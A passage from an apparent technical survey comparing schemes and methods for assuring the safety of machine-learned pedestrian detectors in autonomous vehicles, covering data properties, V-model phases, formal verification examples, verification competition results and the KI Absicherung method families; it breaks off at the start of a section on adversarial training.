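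Engineers encode the requirements as tests during verification, but no stage in this loop covers writing them. The scheme therefore has no obvious place for a method for deciding whether a pedestrian detector must also find people lying on the road. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a process for building a safety case for a learned component. AMLAS has the survey's four stages and two earlier ones, in which engineers define the scope of the safety case and then derive the safety requirements.

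### Fourteen properties

This table gives an example of each property for a pedestrian detector. Several of the examples come from SMIRK's requirements.

| Product | Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | Relevant | The data match the intended use and environment | Images show roads from a car's viewpoint, without snow if snow is outside the ODD |
| Data sets | Complete | The samples cover the possible inputs in suitable combinations | Images show people at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
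| Data sets | Balanced | Classes and features occur in suitable proportions | Images include enough women, men and children |
| Data sets | Accurate | Measurements and labels reflect reality | Each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian |
| Model | Performant | The model scores well on measures that matter in the system | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Model | Robust | The model copes with inputs that differ from the training data | The detector finds people in unfamiliar clothes |
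| Model | Reusable | Other systems can use the model or parts of it | A cyclist detector reuses the layers that respond to arms and legs |
| Model | Interpretable | The model helps people analyse its output | A heat map highlights the pixels behind a detection |
| Verification results | Comprehensive | The results cover all requirements, operating conditions and earlier properties | Tests include children, runners and people at the edge of the image |
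| Verification results | Contextually relevant | The tests correspond to things that matter in use | Tests vary the weather instead of only the image contrast |
| Verification results | Comprehensible | People can understand the results and act on them | The report describes which pedestrians the detector misses |
| Deployed model | Fit for purpose | The model works in this particular system | The detector processes ten images a second on the actual hardware |
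| Deployed model | Tolerated | The system copes with occasional wrong outputs | A rule rejects a "pedestrian" floating in the air |
| Deployed model | Adaptable | Engineers can change the model easily | The car installs a new detector while parked |

Ashmore and colleagues treat relevance as a matter of validation, because it concerns behaviour in the real world, and the other three properties of data as matters of verification.

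Engineers judge completeness by comparing the data with the conditions in which the system will operate, and balance by comparing parts of the data with each other. A set with 5,000 images of adults and 5,000 of children is balanced by age group, but it is incomplete if all the images show sunshine and the car will also drive in rain. Balance also depends on which features the engineers count. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), an earlier description of the AMLAS process, notes that data with equal numbers in each class may still be biased in features such as gender. SMIRK's developers wanted balance by gender and age, but all the children in the simulator's catalogue were boys and all the road workers were men.

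To define completeness, Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets of inputs. The input domain $\mathcal{I}$ contains everything the model can accept. It has three subsets that matter for safety:

- The operational domain $\mathcal{O}$ contains the inputs to expect in the intended environment.
- The failure domain $\mathcal{F}$ contains the inputs that may arrive when another part of the system fails.
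- The adversarial domain $\mathcal{A}$ contains the inputs that an attacker may supply.

An image with a fly on the camera lens belongs to $\mathcal{O}$ because the fly comes from the environment, whereas an image taken through a cracked lens belongs to $\mathcal{F}$. No data set can cover $\mathcal{I}$, because a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 shades allows $256^{65{,}536}$ inputs, which has more than 157,000 digits. A team therefore has to argue about each of the three subsets separately. The scheme includes broken hardware, which Bosch's lists leave out, and attacks, which SMIRK's developers left out.

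### From method to property

Each stage has its own table of methods. Ticks mark the activities that use a method. Solid stars mark the properties it supports, and hollow stars mark those it partially supports.

One method in the data management table is to look for empty regions in the data. Suppose engineers plot every training image for a pedestrian detector by the pedestrian's distance and speed. If no points lie beyond 60 metres and above 3 metres per second, the detector has not been trained on distant runners. The search is part of analysis and may also guide augmentation. It has a solid star for completeness and a hollow star for balance, the latter because engineers can similarly look for regions that contain only one class. After training, the system can treat the detector's output with caution when a new input falls well inside an empty region.

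The verification table includes counterexample-guided data augmentation, a form of testing. Engineers test the model on systematically modified images and record each failure in a table, with columns for features such as brightness and surroundings. If this table shows, for example, that the model misses people in dark clothes beside hedges, engineers can add images of such people and retrain it. The method has a solid star for comprehensibility because it gives engineers an explanation they can act on. Formal verification can also produce counterexamples, but these are often just inputs mathematically close to a known image, which give engineers little idea of what to change.

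SMIRK's anomaly check is a form of monitoring for distribution shift, a deployment method with solid stars for fitness for purpose and tolerance. The check uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image by about 97% and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained on the development images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones poorly. If the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the system rejects the object. The rejection is permanent, so one bad frame can make the system ignore a real pedestrian in all later frames. The system skips the check for objects closer than 10 metres because the results are highly unreliable at that range.

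The stars in the survey's tables record only benefits. The tables have no mark for how much a method helps or for side effects, such as the large increase in missed pedestrians caused by SMIRK's check. Sorting by stage can also separate uses of the same technique. Augmentation with altered images, for example, appears in the tables for both data management and model learning.

### Turning properties into requirements

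Starting with desired properties helps in practice mainly because engineers can turn them into requirements. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK and grouped them under the survey's four properties of data, with seven each for relevance and completeness and three each for balance and accuracy. A separate table links the data requirements to those for the detector. For example, the detector must locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, so each labelled box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so.

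The 2021 AMLAS guidance shows how precise such a requirement may need to be. A person takes up many pixels, so a limit of 50 centimetres has no clear meaning until someone decides which point counts as the person's position. The guidance suggests recording the part of the body closest to the roadway. A reviewer can use a rule like this to check a particular label, whereas Bosch's concern about labelling quality warns a team about poor labels in general.

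The approach has spread beyond cars. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assuring the ethics of AI systems, describes a process for deriving assurance requirements for each life-cycle phase from a set of desired properties.

Meeting a requirement on the data does not guarantee that the model works. SMIRK's developers required the data to include images with partial views of pedestrians but didn't specify how many, and the network still missed many pedestrians at the edge of the picture. Some requirements, such as the detector's minimum speed of ten images a second, don't depend on the data.

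### Comparing properties with concerns

The survey's fourteen properties don't correspond one-to-one with the fourteen concerns in Bosch's 2024 list. The matches below come from comparing the definitions and the methods the survey discusses under each property.

| Bosch concern | Closest properties in the survey |
|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Complete, contextually relevant |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Complete |
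| Distributional shift over time | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable |
| Leakage in the development cycle | None |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Accurate |
| Susceptibility to biases | Relevant, complete, balanced |
| Domain mismatch | Relevant |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Performant, robust |
| Uncertainty quantification | Performant, tolerated |
| Brittleness | Complete, robust, comprehensive |
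| Incomprehensibility | Interpretable, comprehensible, fit for purpose |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Comprehensive, contextually relevant |
| Evaluation that ignores safety | Performant, contextually relevant |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases | Complete, balanced, comprehensive |

The concern of labelling quality and the property of accuracy come closest to a one-to-one match, but accuracy also covers imprecise sensors and errors in the software that collects the data. Most concerns match several properties because one cause can introduce faults into the outputs of several stages. For example, the survey places manipulated training images, changes to the training procedure and formal proofs of robustness in three different stages, though all three relate to brittleness.

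Bosch's leakage concern has no matching property in the 2019 survey, although both schemes use the word. Bosch's engineers use it when information from the test data influences development, while Ashmore and colleagues use it when the training data contain information the system will lack in use, such as a patient number that happens to reveal who already has a diagnosis. Ashmore and colleagues deal with Bosch's problem by making a separate verification set one of the products of data management, so they don't need a property for it.

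Reusability has no matching safety concern. Its main benefit is lower cost, and it can harm safety because a reused model may bring its faults into the new system. A team that used the survey's properties as safety goals would have to treat reusability differently from the rest.

### Methods on the timeline of a whole system

Ashmore and colleagues cover the learned component through its integration, monitoring and updating, but not the assurance of the overall system. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) instead sorts techniques along the timeline of the whole system, in three phases based on the V-model, a standard diagram of engineering steps. Its intended readers include people who buy autonomous systems for government.

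| Phase | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Development | AI safety research, learning from human feedback, uncertainty estimation, cost-sensitive learning, formal methods |
| Acquisition | Standards, software testing, automated test generation, metrics |
| Sustainment | Runtime monitoring, resilience engineering |

Some methods are assigned to a different stage when the life cycle is divided differently. Ashmore and colleagues put formal verification after training, whereas Ellis and colleagues put formal methods under development. One reason is that engineers can use formal methods to construct a controller from a specification as well as to check a finished one. Ellis and colleagues suggest that model checking, which searches a model of the system for violations of its specification, may fit better under acquisition.

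Confidence estimates also move from deployment in the survey, where they are listed because the system uses them to detect wrong outputs, to development in the mapping. Both placements make sense, because developers have to build the estimate before the car can use it. A label such as "development" is therefore ambiguous unless the scheme specifies whether it refers to building a method or using it.

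The mapping has no category for data management. A buyer using it to plan an evaluation would find techniques for generating tests but no entry for labelling rules or for checking that the training data are complete.

Ellis and colleagues also classify techniques by whether they evaluate the whole system, a learned component or a conventional component. SMIRK's tests show why this distinction matters. Engineers divided the area where the detector's box and the labelled box overlapped by the total area the two boxes covered, and counted a result below 0.5 as a false detection. In one image the result was 0.4 because the detector drew a box much larger than the pedestrian. This was an error at the component level, but braking would have been correct if that pedestrian had been in the car's path. Borg and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the whole system as well as single images.

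According to Ellis and colleagues, most research supports development, and more is needed on acquisition and sustainment. They base this on the number of references in each part of their paper, which is weak evidence because they chose the references themselves and call the mapping preliminary. The 2019 survey gives some support to the claim about sustainment, because only two of its deployment methods help engineers update a model. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that few manufacturers, if any, had large numbers of autonomous systems in use at the time.

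### Thirty-five open challenges

Ashmore and colleagues list 35 problems for further research.

| Stage | Open challenges |
|---|---|
| Data management (11) | Detecting hidden backdoors; showing that synthetic data suit the real environment; detecting and correcting leakage; measuring completeness for normal operation; obtaining samples of system failures; measuring completeness for attacks; finding small, isolated groups of one class; understanding the effects of feature imbalance; correcting that imbalance; keeping human labellers consistent; verifying complex simulations |
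| Model learning (10) | Choosing measures that reflect the context of use; balancing several measures at run time; using context to tune hyperparameters; understanding the effects of hyperparameters; separating the effects of different disturbances; inferring real-world robustness from metrics; recognising similar contexts for reuse; ensuring that reused models are free of faults; explaining complex models as a whole; inferring general properties from single explanations |
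| Model verification (8) | Detecting and preventing typical errors; justifying measures of test coverage; formally verifying models other than neural networks; mapping requirements to model features; generating synthetic tests for any application; linking states in reinforcement learning to real situations; using formal counterexamples to improve models; using test failures to guide training |
| Model deployment (6) | Detecting distribution shift in time; recording the right information for accident investigations; measuring confidence; designing monitors that protect without being too restrictive; understanding how independent models trained on the same data are; managing diversity across a fleet |

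Progress on the challenge of test coverage has come mainly from ruling out proposed measures. A popular one was neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test data activate. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues doubted whether anyone had shown its practical value. Ellis and colleagues report that later studies found it an insufficient measure for testing.

Researchers have made more progress on mapping requirements to models. Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as an example. It must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate all three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit.

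The translation is incomplete because a single score doesn't show which of the three requirements a detector fails. Paterson and colleagues themselves write that one number is rarely enough to define safe performance, and they ask for additional evidence that a detector with this score meets the original requirements. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) also warn in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not work well for machine learning.

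The stop-sign example also makes robustness more concrete. The detector must reach the same score at different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage, so engineers can test real conditions instead of abstract changes to pixels. The effects of these conditions are still hard to separate, because each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations.

There has been less progress on other challenges. Ashmore and colleagues expect labellers to disagree about whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still find it particularly difficult to set limits on such variation when labelling requires judgement, and they suggest staff training. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that ends before deployment, so it doesn't address the challenge about reinforcement learning.

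Paterson and colleagues write that engineers can derive appropriate behaviour for the system only if the description of the ODD is complete, and that how to ensure this is also still being researched. Even a well-translated requirement for the stop-sign detector may therefore omit conditions that the car will meet.

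## The 2020 survey by phase of the automotive V-model

*A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) also sorts methods by the V-model, but uses the automotive version from ISO 26262. It groups them into four phases: requirements engineering, development, verification and validation. Schwalbe and Schels wrote the survey at Continental to support safety cases that have to pass certification.

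### The V-model and its four phases

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, and engineers draw its process as a V. On the left side, going down, they write the software's safety requirements, design its architecture, and then design and program the individual units. On the right side, going up, they test the units, the integrated software and finally the software on its target hardware. Each test checks the work at the same level on the left. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians would be near the top left, and the test that measured 3.2% would be opposite it.

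A learned component doesn't fit the bottom of the V, because nobody designs or programs the individual units of a pedestrian detector. Schwalbe and Schels keep the standard's phases but use other methods in them, because they judge the standard's own methods insufficient for machine learning. Keeping the phases suits a company that already certifies conventional software, since its departments and documents follow the V and the detector has to work with code that went through the same process.

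The table shows what each phase covers, with examples for a pedestrian detector and the models to which each kind of method applies.

| Phase | Kind of method | Example | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineering | Safety performance measures | Limit the miss rate for people in the foreground | Any detector |
| Requirements engineering | Demand for runtime monitoring | Require the system to reject images unlike the training data | Any model |
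| Development | Use of expert knowledge | Raise the loss for boxes that float in the air | Models trained with a loss function |
| Development | Robust training | Train on manipulated images | Mainly neural networks |
| Development | Uncertainty estimation | Use Monte Carlo dropout | Neural networks with dropout |
| Verification | Solvers | Search for a small pixel change that hides a person | Mainly small neural networks |
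| Verification | Output bounds | Calculate the lowest score that small pixel changes can cause | Neural networks with suitable units |
| Verification | Testing | Add artificial rain to test images | Any model |
| Validation | Heat maps | Mark the pixels behind a detection | Mainly neural networks |
| Validation | Rule extraction | Approximate the detector with if-then rules | Most classifiers |
| Validation | Concept analysis | Check whether an inner layer represents legs | Neural networks with accessible layers |

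The choice of a performance measure belongs with the requirements because it can change which detector a team picks. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) compares several detectors. On the usual benchmark measure, one had an average miss rate of 11.6% and another 11.0%. When only pedestrians in the foreground were counted, their rates were 4.5% and 5.2%, so the order reversed. The paper treats everyone in the foreground as safety-critical and looks for a confidence threshold at which the detector misses none of them. This gives a pass-or-fail requirement, though the result applies only to the images in the dataset.

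### Validation as a search for gaps

Schwalbe and Schels use "validation" to mean the search for missing requirements and test cases, not endurance runs. They therefore place methods for looking inside a network in the validation phase.

Suppose a heat map shows that a detector relies on the stripes of a zebra crossing to find a pedestrian. The detector may still meet every requirement and pass every test if all the test pedestrians were on crossings. After seeing the heat map, the engineers have a reason to add a requirement about people elsewhere on the road, and to add test images for it. Ashmore and colleagues would place the same heat map under model learning, because they treat interpretability as a property of the trained model.

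Rule extraction can reveal a gap in a similar way. If the extracted rules define a pedestrian as taller than wide with visible legs, an engineer will soon notice that they may miss wheelchair users. For concept analysis, engineers collect images with and without a concept, such as legs, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the output of one of the network's inner layers. If the classifier fails, that layer probably contains little usable information about legs. A team whose detector must find people behind parked cars would then want tests in which only the legs are visible.

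None of these methods can show that no gaps remain. The extracted rules only approximate the network, and a heat map can mislead. The open challenges Schwalbe and Schels list are "model introspection with provable guarantees", checking whether data are representative, checking whether redundant models differ enough from each other, including expert knowledge, and building more powerful solvers for verification.

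### A proof for a network with two inputs

A test covers a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated range. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the question in its general form:

$$\exists x:\ \mathcal{P}(x) \land \mathcal{Q}(\mathcal{N}(x))$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $\mathcal{P}$ describes the permitted inputs, and $\mathcal{Q}$ describes the forbidden outputs. Any such $x$ is a counterexample, and if none exists, the requirement holds for every permitted input.

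A solver can answer the question exactly by translating the network into logical constraints and searching for a solution. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes exact translation as very slow and unsuitable for large networks.

The alternative is to calculate bounds on the output. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, explain the idea with a tiny network for an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance $x$ to an intruding aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's approach angle $y$, between 1 and 5. Its output $f$ is a steering angle, which must not exceed 20. The two hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones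 with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x+3y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x+y), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2$$

The simplest method pushes the lowest and highest values through the network one layer at a time.

| Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 | 2·6 + 3·5 = 27 |
| $h_2$ | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| $f$ | 11 − 11 = 0 | 27 − 5 = 22 |

This proves that the output always lies between 0 and 22. It doesn't prove the requirement, because 22 is more than 20.

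The bound is loose because the calculation treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. No input can produce an output of 22, because that would need both $h_1 = 27$, which requires $x = 6$ and $y = 5$, and $h_2 = 5$, which requires $x = 4$ and $y = 1$.

Wang and colleagues reduce the error by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. Both hidden units are always positive in this range, so the ReLUs change nothing and $f = (2x+3y) - (x+y) = x + 2y$. The output therefore ranges from 6 to 16, which proves the requirement with a margin.

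The formulas stop working when a ReLU is active for only some of the inputs. If a hidden unit computed $x - y$, for example, its value before the ReLU could be anywhere from −1 to 5, and no single linear formula would describe its output. Their program, ReluVal, then replaces the formula with a numeric range, here 0 to 5, which doesn't preserve how the unit relates to the others. To recover some precision, it splits the input range and calculates the output range for each part separately. In the original example, splitting the angle at 3 gives outputs from 2 to 16 for the lower half and from 6 to 20 for the upper half. With this split, even the simple method can prove the requirement, but only by a narrow margin.

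Splitting takes little computation with two inputs, but a camera image has thousands, and the number of parts can grow enormously. Wang and colleagues mainly tested ReluVal on networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system with five inputs, where it was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, a leading solver. Within four hours, it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled in five days. On 5,000 small test images of handwritten digits, it could prove for only 39.4% that changing each pixel value by up to 5 would not alter the network's answer.

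### Formal verification of perception networks by 2026

Verification tools have improved rapidly on small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an annual contest between these tools. The contest included 186 questions about the aircraft networks, some of which had originally taken days to answer. Three tools answered all of them within a time limit of 116 seconds per question. The most successful tools combine bounds on formulas with systematic splitting, as ReluVal did.

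Perception is much harder to analyse formally. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on finding objects in sonar images, calls formal analysis of full-size detectors infeasible in most cases. The 2026 competition included a detector based on the widely used YOLOv2, but the detector's designers had replaced most of the network with a much smaller one, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a simplified detector with the same image size.

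The property that the tools are meant to prove for this detector is also weak. After any small change to the pixels, at least one box must still identify the same object with a sufficient score. A detector could satisfy this property and still report a pedestrian in an empty lane, which might make the car brake for no reason.

Other results on images show how narrow the guarantees can be. One set of 100 properties concerns networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object from images of 32 by 56 pixels when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools proved 93 of the properties and found counterexamples to six. This is an achievement, but a camera on a moving car shakes far more than these properties allow.

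Larger disturbances make it harder to train an accurate network. Ladner and colleagues include networks that classify small colour photographs and were trained specifically to be provable. One network classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, and a tool could prove 66% of all images safe from pixel changes of up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, the tool could not answer 2,994 of 60,000 questions within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

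Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by replacing the pixels with a few meaningful inputs. One network in the competition uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. Its developers attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The verification tools then had to consider only four inputs, and nine of them solved all 60 verification problems. The proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate, so engineers still have to show that a real camera would not produce very different ones.

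They can also accept a weaker guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues describe a tool with an option based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on sample data to set bounds for new cases. The option works better with large networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) is one of a growing number of papers that combine such statistics with a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion. Adding the model addresses another weakness of the competition's tools, which analyse a network in isolation from the system around it, as *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) points out.

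A safety case that relies on a proof must also explain why the program that produced the proof can be trusted. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and another tool gave 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug. The second-placed tool gave none, even though its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check. They still describe neural network verification as "an open problem".

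A faster tool wouldn't be enough to prove that SMIRK meets its 7% limit, because a formal proof requires a mathematical description of the permitted inputs, and none exists for pedestrians in general. Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular image won't make the detector miss the pedestrian in it, but they still need tests to estimate how many pedestrians it will miss on the road.

### Methods outside the phases or in several of them

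The 2020 survey's phases end with validation and leave out integration and operation, so runtime monitoring appears only as a requirement. A team could use the survey to decide that its detector needs an anomaly check like SMIRK's, but the survey has no phase for connecting the check to the brake, deciding what the car does after an alarm, or reviewing alarms from cars on the road. The four stages of Ashmore and colleagues cover this work under deployment.

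The omission matters more when a method combines a proof with a monitor. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* describes a "shield", a program that intercepts a robot's unsafe actions. A shield uses computing time at every step and can disrupt the robot's normal behaviour. Engineers can reduce both problems by proving that the robot's network is safe for most inputs, then switching the shield on only for the rest. The proof falls under verification in the 2020 survey, but the survey has no phase for the shield, even though the safety argument depends on both.

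Some methods also recur in several phases. One is the interval calculation for the tiny network. Engineers can use it to verify a finished network or build it into the loss function during development, so that training favours networks with tight bounds. Several networks in the 2026 competition were trained this way. Schwalbe's later scheme handles such methods more easily, because the stage is only one of three things it records about each method.

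Using the same method in both training and verification doesn't always weaken the evidence. A correct proof remains valid even if developers trained the network to make the proof easy, but a good score on test images means little once developers have trained on them. Developers therefore have to record in the safety case what they used each method for, as well as its name.

### Rabe and colleagues' survey of the whole process

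In *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain* (2021), Rabe, Milz and Mäder sorted research papers by phase of a process that includes integration. They took the first 40 results from each of four digital libraries, removed unsuitable papers, and added eight from the references of the rest, for a total of 52. They also recorded whether each proposal was evaluated qualitatively, quantitatively or not at all.

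| Phase | Papers | No evaluation | Qualitative | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying the operational domain | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Preparing data | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training and checking the model | 32 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| Integrating the model | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers of papers add up to 60 because some papers contribute to several phases. Rabe and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the model and neglects the other phases. Of the 32 papers on models, 23 have quantitative results, compared with one of the nine on specification. This may be partly because a detector's accuracy is easier to measure than the quality of a hazard analysis. A quantitative result doesn't mean that a method is ready for use. Only five of the papers tested their methods in real-world implementations, and most of the others used simulations.

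The counts also depend on the search terms, which included "verification", "testing" and "requirements" but not "monitoring" or "integration". Papers on monitoring or integration may therefore have ranked below the first 40 results. The survey also excluded methods that work only for driver assistance, so a paper specifically about an emergency brake like SMIRK would not have qualified.

The integration phase contains the methods for which the 2020 survey has no proper category. Six of its ten papers deal with runtime monitors, and the other four with system architectures. One monitor is a wrapper that estimates the uncertainty of each output while the car is driving. Another is a supervisor that prevents dangerous combinations of vehicle behaviour and traffic situation.

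The later survey also gives data their own phase. In the V-model scheme, engineers specify the data under requirements, use them in development, and ask under validation whether they are representative. Data teams can find their methods more easily in the later survey, but the V-model scheme makes it easier for safety engineers to see what each method is supposed to establish.

The largest difference is that Rabe and colleagues combine verification and validation with training in one phase. Within that phase, they count 15 papers on training and 17 on checking the model. But they list a paper on visualising how image networks reach their outputs under training, whereas Schwalbe and Schels would treat such visualisations as validation. A reader comparing the two surveys only by phase name could conclude that one of them has overlooked the method.

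Some methods appear under more than one heading in this survey too. Fault injection, in which engineers introduce errors to see how a system reacts, appears under specification because one team uses it to find hazards before any software exists. It also appears under model checking because other researchers use it to find the parts of a finished network where an error would do the most harm.

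## The method families of the KI Absicherung project

The German project KI Absicherung gave much of the country's car industry a common test case and structured its safety argument around Bosch's 2020 list of concerns. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, it ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million, €19.2 million of it from the federal government. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS coordinated the scientific work. The other partners included the carmakers Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch and Continental, and several universities.

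The project's test case was detecting pedestrians in single frames from a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as finding the detector's insufficiencies, making them measurable and mitigating them, in a way the whole industry could agree on.

Schwalbe shows the project's procedure as a chain from method to safety case. Suppose engineers worry that sensor noise makes the detector miss people. Their method is to add noisy images to the training data. Their metric is the share of pedestrians the detector misses in noisy images, and their evidence is the difference in that share with and without the extra training. They then have to argue that this evidence supports a claim in the safety case, such as that the detector copes with the noise expected in its ODD. If the result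 is poor, they improve the detector and test again.

### Nine families in one survey

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods that could come first in this chain. The survey, which Schwalbe co-wrote, later became the first part of the project's book, *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022). Houben and colleagues expect a safety case to need many of these methods because most address only one weakness.

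They set out to cover methods that detect, quantify or mitigate insufficiencies, but don't sort the families by these roles. The last column of this table does, based on their descriptions.

| Family | What engineers change | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset optimisation | Training and test data | Detects unfamiliar or difficult inputs; mitigates gaps in the data |
| Robust training | Loss function and training settings | Mitigates sensitivity to altered inputs |
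| Adversarial attacks | Input images for attacks; the network, its training or its inputs for defences | Attacks detect brittleness; defences mitigate it |
| Interpretability | Often nothing, sometimes the network's structure | Detects faulty reasoning |
| Uncertainty | Training, or the processing of outputs | Quantifies how far to trust an output |
| Aggregation | The number of networks, sensors or frames behind a decision | Quantifies uncertainty; mitigates individual errors |
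| Verification | Test inputs | Detects errors; quantifies performance |
| Architecture | The network's layers and tasks | Mitigates poor generalisation and slow computation |
| Model compression | The number and precision of the weights | Mitigates slow computation |

The Lamarr Institute's plain-language summary, *The path to secure AI*, counts eight families because it combines robust training with adversarial attacks. It also renames the seventh family "verification and validation". The survey concentrates on verification and notes that engineers usually validate the finished product by testing it extensively in real conditions.

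**Dataset optimisation.** Labelling images is expensive, so in active learning people label only the images on which the network is most uncertain. Another approach is to search for corner cases, a term Houben and colleagues use for any input that makes the network behave wrongly, however common it is. Engineers can find some of these inputs without labels. For instance, changing an image's contrast shouldn't alter the steering angle, so any image where it does is a corner case.

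**Robust training.** Stability training adds a term to the loss function that grows when the network gives different outputs for a clean image and an altered copy. Houben and colleagues consider robustness against ordinary disturbances, such as noise and weather, highly relevant to safety, and suggest that robustness against attacks may be more of a security issue. Researchers have tested most robust training methods on small image-classification datasets and very few on object detection, so good published results are weak evidence that a method will work for a pedestrian detector.

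**Adversarial attacks.** An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the car's network, because patterns computed for one network often mislead others. A single pattern can also work on many images. A printed patch can suppress every detection in an image without covering any of the objects, so a poster on one side of the road might stop the network from detecting a pedestrian on the other. Some defences change the network or its training, while others clean up the image before the network processes it. Defences that clean up the image are easier to reuse with another network, but most of them work by hiding the gradients that attackers use. Houben and colleagues cite research showing that hiding gradients isn't enough for a reliable defence.

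**Interpretability.** Heat maps are hard to check because nobody knows what a correct one would look like. Researchers therefore remove the pixels that the map ranks as most important and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. Heat maps also leave out relationships. If a network recognises a sleeping person by their closed eyes, the map marks the eyes but doesn't show that the network relies on them being closed. If-then rules can express this, but engineers must first extract features such as "eyes" from the pixels.

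**Uncertainty.** Houben and colleagues estimate that Monte Carlo dropout increases the computation for each image by a factor of 20 to 100. A detector that normally takes 5 milliseconds would then take 100 to 500 milliseconds, unless the hardware does the repeated runs in parallel. SMIRK must process ten images a second, which allows only 100 milliseconds for each. Restricting dropout to the last layer reduces the factor to between 2 and 10. Another method is to calculate how much the network's weights would have to change if its prediction were true, on the assumption that wrong predictions conflict more with what the network has learned.

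**Aggregation.** Engineers can train several networks for the same task and compare or combine their outputs, though each added network requires more computation. The benefit depends on whether the networks make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 cases. If the second detector also misses half of the people the first one misses, this happens once in 200 cases, 50 times as often. Fingscheidt and colleagues call this the "curse of correlation". The family also includes methods that compare successive video frames, which the project's single-frame test case couldn't cover.

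The **verification** family includes differential testing, in which engineers train several networks for the same task and look for images on which the networks disagree. This method can't find weaknesses that the networks share. If they all miss a wheelchair user, for example, they agree, so the test doesn't flag the image. The family also includes runtime monitors, called "observers", so its methods apply both before and after the car goes on sale.

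**Architecture.** Developers can train one network for several tasks, such as estimating depth and labelling each pixel by object type. The tasks share most of the computation, and developers can penalise contradictions between their outputs, such as a sharp jump in depth in the middle of an object.

**Model compression.** Schwalbe counts high power consumption and slow computation as safety concerns. Compression addresses both by removing weights or storing them less precisely. The survey reports that one method made two older image-classification networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, 35 and 49 times smaller without losing accuracy. These networks had many superfluous weights, and the more compact SqueezeNet became only about 10 times smaller. Another study in the survey found that simple compression makes networks less robust, which a team could miss if it checked its detector only for accuracy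 on clean images.

The families are named for different kinds of things. "Architecture" is something engineers change, "uncertainty" is a property they measure, and "verification" is an activity, so some methods belong in more than one family. For example, Houben and colleagues describe adversarial training both as dataset optimisation and as a defence against attacks.

### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, developers look for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. In adversarial training, they look for weights that still give a low loss after someone has altered each image in the most harmful way allowed:

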